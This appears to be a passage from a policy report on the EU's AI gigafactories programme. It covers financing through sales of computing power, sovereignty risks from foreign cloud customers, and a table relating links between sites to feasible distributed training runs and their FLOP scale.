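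EU officials told reporters that gigafactory operators should be able to cover their running costs by selling computing power, because it is scarce and valuable, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies* (2026). Public buyers will commit to a share of the computing time in advance, which EuroHPC JU expects to help attract more than €20 billion in private investment.

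The other main argument is independence. The EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the plan as risky on this point. The rules let foreign cloud companies become major customers, and EuroHPC JU exempts the services they sell from most of its independence requirements. These customers could use the gigafactories' full capacity, but they would then decide what to train, as OpenAI does in Abu Dhabi.

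A lack of chips doesn't explain why the first version of Apertus trailed its rivals, but it did cut short the training of the second. A gigafactory is most likely to produce a strong model if the government first chooses a capable team and then reserves a large block of chips for it. The current rules don't guarantee this.

A cross-border gigafactory should do its pretraining at its largest site and use the smaller ones for other work, unless its builders pay for links much faster than those of research networks.

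### Which link supports which job

The table applies to the three example sites and a model like EUROPA's. The last column assumes 204 days of training at 35 percent utilization, the longest run that makes sense if methods improve quickly. Dense models need much less bandwidth.

| Link between each pair of sites | Distance | Workable method | Largest plausible job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 Gb/s | any | pretraining at one site; reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments at the others | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining |
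| 400 Gb/s to 1 Tb/s | any | infrequent synchronization with compressed changes | equivalent to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site, if results from much smaller models hold |
| 10 Tb/s | up to about 1,000 km | synchronous training, with long waits | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20 Tb/s | up to about 1,000 km | synchronous training, with some waiting | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 32 Tb/s | up to about 1,000 km | synchronous training at nearly full speed | up to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP; tested only with a dense model on 3,072 chips |
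| 32 Tb/s | about 5,000 km | synchronous training, slowed by delay | about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP; no published test |
| 100 Tb/s or more | tens of km | ordinary training, as if at one site | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP; companies already do this with more chips |
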